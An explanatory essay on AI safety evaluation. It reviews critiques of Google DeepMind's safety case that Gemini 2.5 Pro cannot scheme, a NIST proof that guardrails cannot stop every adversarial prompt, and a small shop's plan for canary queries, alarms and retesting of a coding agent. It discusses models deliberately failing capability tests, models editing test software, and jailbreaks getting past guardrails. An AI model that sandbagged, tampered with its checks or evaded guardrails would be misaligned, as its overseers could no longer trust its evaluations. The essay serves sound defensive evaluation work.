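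A harm estimate weighted by exposure depends on how many people use a model as well as how safe it is. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's model carried about 14 times the potential harm of Anthropic's in one category of serious cases. The two models gave substandard replies equally often (12.5%), but the estimate assumed that ChatGPT reached about 20 times as many teenagers. By these figures, OpenAI's model had lower potential harm per conversation. The estimate could help a health agency decide where to act first, but not which model to prefer.

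### Eleven tests that count as about three

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is unusually explicit about its reasoning, so outsiders can see where it is weak. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it understood something of its own circumstances and could use that knowledge. The company then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both and concluded that it had neither.

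The company used eleven tests of situational awareness. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, nine of them follow one pattern, in which the model has to realise that it can finish a task only by changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests.

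Counting variants of one task as separate tests can greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model with the relevant awareness still fails each kind of task half the time, perhaps because it gives up too early, while a model without it always fails. If the eleven tests were independent, the aware model would fail all of them about once in 2,000 attempts, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the model lacking awareness would be about 2,000. If nine of the tests are variants of one kind of task, there are in effect only three independent tests. The aware model would fail all three one time in eight, and the ratio would be only 8. The nine variants provide a little more evidence than one test, because they show that the result doesn't depend on the details of a single task, but far less than nine independent tests would.

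A second problem would remain even if the tasks were more varied. The tests record actions, such as whether the model edited the file. If a model leaves the file alone, the record can't show whether it

failed to understand its situation or understood and chose not to act. A model with some strategic awareness might also have a reason to fail a test of that awareness. Google DeepMind acknowledged that models might underperform deliberately, but the reviewers found no measure in the safety case to rule this out. They suggest techniques that draw out hidden abilities and methods that examine the model's internal activity.

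The shop doesn't face this problem because its claim is about what the agent does, and it can count how often the agent reads customer records. The problem arises when a tester concludes that a model cannot do something because it did not do it in a test. A single success, however, is enough to show that the model has the ability.

The reviewers also found that the main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, was much broader than the evidence, which covered only harm through scheming. They point to the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. This happened without anyone needing to hide anything, so it is a good objection to the broad claim. It only weakens the narrower claim, because it shows that a single bad change can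 get past ordinary oversight, and a scheming model might therefore need less stealth than Google DeepMind assumed.

The safety case also didn't specify whether its claim applied to the model alone or to the model with its tools and memory. It left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within the laboratory or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

Some of this criticism may be too severe for the document's purpose, because the reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision although they couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case for one. They also note that safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of about one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, demonstrating that probability per run would take about three billion runs without a failure. No developer could test an AI agent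 that many times, so developers have reason to limit what the agent can reach and gather other kinds of evidence rather than keep adding behavioural tests.

Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The review reports no reply, and the company doesn't seem to have published one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a level for tracking stealth and situational awareness, but it was published ten days before the review's date and isn't a response to these criticisms.

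### What the NIST result rules out

Even the shop's plan can't rule out a prompt that gets past the guardrail. In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Vassilev adapted the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a fixed set of mathematical rules will always leave some true statements unproved.

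The theorem concerns whether such a prompt exists, not how common or hard to find it is. A guardrail that fails on one prompt in a trillion and one that fails on half of all prompts would both count as not universally robust. The shop's claim is about a rate in a given kind of task, so the theorem doesn't contradict it.

Guardrails are still worth improving despite this result. NIST notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. It recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails in response, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than an attacker has.

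The theorem deals with policies that sort prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it also gives no reason to think that a clever prompt can defeat every kind of restriction. If the agent has no password for the customer database and no other route to the data, no prompt can give it access, even one that changes what it asks for.

At least in the preprint, the mathematics in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) also does not fully support its conclusion. The proof identifies a truth that a guardrail cannot verify, but that truth is about the length of the shortest program that would output a given prompt, which a guardrail doesn't need to know to block the prompt. The proof considers only prompts that the policy already blocks, so it would need a further argument to show that some harmful prompt gets through. A useless guardrail that refuses everything is also finite,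 and no prompt gets past it. The long record of successful jailbreaks is therefore a better reason than the theorem to assume that filters will sometimes fail.

### Testing after launch

Once the agent is live, the shop can't switch off the guardrail to see what happens, but it can send the guardrail a forbidden query. A script could do this every day through the same harness the agent uses, requesting a fake customer's data so that nothing leaks if the query succeeds. The resulting flag should go all the way to the employee who reviews flags, since a monitoring system can lose many flags before anyone reads them.

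Planting one forbidden query a day quickly reveals a guardrail that has stopped working, because the first query gets through. If the guardrail misses a fifth of forbidden queries, there is about a 96% chance that at least one planted query gets through within two weeks. A fault that affects only 1% of queries would take about 300 days to reveal with similar confidence, so planted queries can't replace a larger test.

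The shop also needs an alarm that goes off when the guardrail stops blocking queries. If the guardrail normally blocks five queries a day, a day without any blocks would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and somebody should investigate. If it normally blocks one a week, even three weeks without a block would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so a lack of blocks is weaker evidence of a failure and the planted queries matter more. The alarm has to run on separate software so that it still works if the guardrail crashes. A daily planted request would probably have exposed the failure of Anthropic's biological-risk classifier within a day.

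The agent shouldn't be able to edit the planted queries, the alarm or the tests. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case point out that test software is code, which a model deployed inside a company might be able to change. The shop's agent is used to maintain code, so the shop should keep all three somewhere the agent can't write to.

Results for one version don't automatically apply to the next. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first public release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. That rule suits a claim about what a model can do. The shop's claim is about a whole system, and a change can break its guardrail without making the model more capable. The shop therefore needs to retest after more kinds of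 change, though most of these retests can be small.

| Change | What the shop reruns |
|---|---|
| An edit to the prompt, the permissions or the harness | All the scripts |
| A new tool or data source | All the scripts, a new one for each new route to customer records, and 100 agent runs |
| A new model | The whole plan |
| A change to the test itself | The old agent on the new test |

Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it that a model might reach a dangerous level of ability before the next assessment. The shop could set a similar threshold for how often the agent tries to read customer records. If that rate rises from 30% to 45% of tempting tasks, the shop should find out why, even if the guardrail still blocks every attempt.

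Once every agent passes a test, it is no longer useful for comparing them, but it may still be worth keeping. Before deleting it, the shop should run its known-unsafe script on the test. If the script fails, the test can still detect a broken guardrail and is worth keeping as a routine check. If the script passes too, the test detects nothing and the shop should retire it. Either way, the shop should stop citing the test as evidence that one agent is safer than another.

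### Cost, secrecy and incentives

The shop's plan needs 1,050 agent runs. At the $5 to $15 per run in Bhardwaj's cost estimate, that comes to between about $5,000 and $16,000 each time the shop changes models. That cost is a serious objection for a small business, so it makes sense to spend less on testing the agent's behaviour and more on limiting its access. Removing the database password from the agent's machine may take an afternoon, and the scripts can then check whether any route to the data remains. The full plan is worth the money only if the agent needs some access to the data for its work.

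Outside review also takes considerable time. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. That is little work compared with developing a leading model, but three months is a long delay for a company that is about to release one.

Deciding whether to keep a test secret is harder, because developers can train on any test that is public. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One said that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone, because it will soon end up in models' training data. He therefore estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset he publishes. But if the items are secret, outsiders cannot discover that half of them are harmless or that the grader is wrong.

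Developers can resolve much of this conflict by being open about everything except the test items. The reviewers of the safety case recommend publishing the argument, assumptions, thresholds and known limits. Where a developer has to withhold something, it should state that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Before the first run, a developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test items, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. When the developer later retires and releases the items, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that they are the originals.

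Of the five people interviewed, only the one who sets expiration dates regularly updates his benchmark. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They cited the time and money required and the lack of reward. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone used it. Another needed new data that was hard to get. The field has no agreed rules for when to revise or retire a benchmark.

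Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, are too few to show how common this is, but their accounts fit Yu and colleagues' finding that 89% of benchmarks use fixed data. Li and colleagues suggest that bodies such as NIST could collect information on who uses each benchmark and pass it to the benchmark's developers. That would help motivate the developers, though somebody would still have to pay for the updates.

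The interviewees who work in industry rely on internal tests rather than published benchmarks for their own decisions, and they keep revising those tests in response to user logs, complaints and red-teaming. These tests are probably more relevant to the product, but companies rarely share them, and a company that can revise a test whenever it dislikes the result can always pass eventually. One interviewee thought that published safety benchmarks are often part of a public relations campaign and that a bad score has no clear consequence.

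Writing the decision into the plan gives a bad score a consequence, at least if someone outside the company has a copy. The shop could send its plan to its insurer or its largest business customer before the first run. It could still revise the test later, but it would have to record each change and run the old agent on the new version. If the old agent's score also improves, the test has become easier, and the shop can't credit the whole improvement to the new agent.
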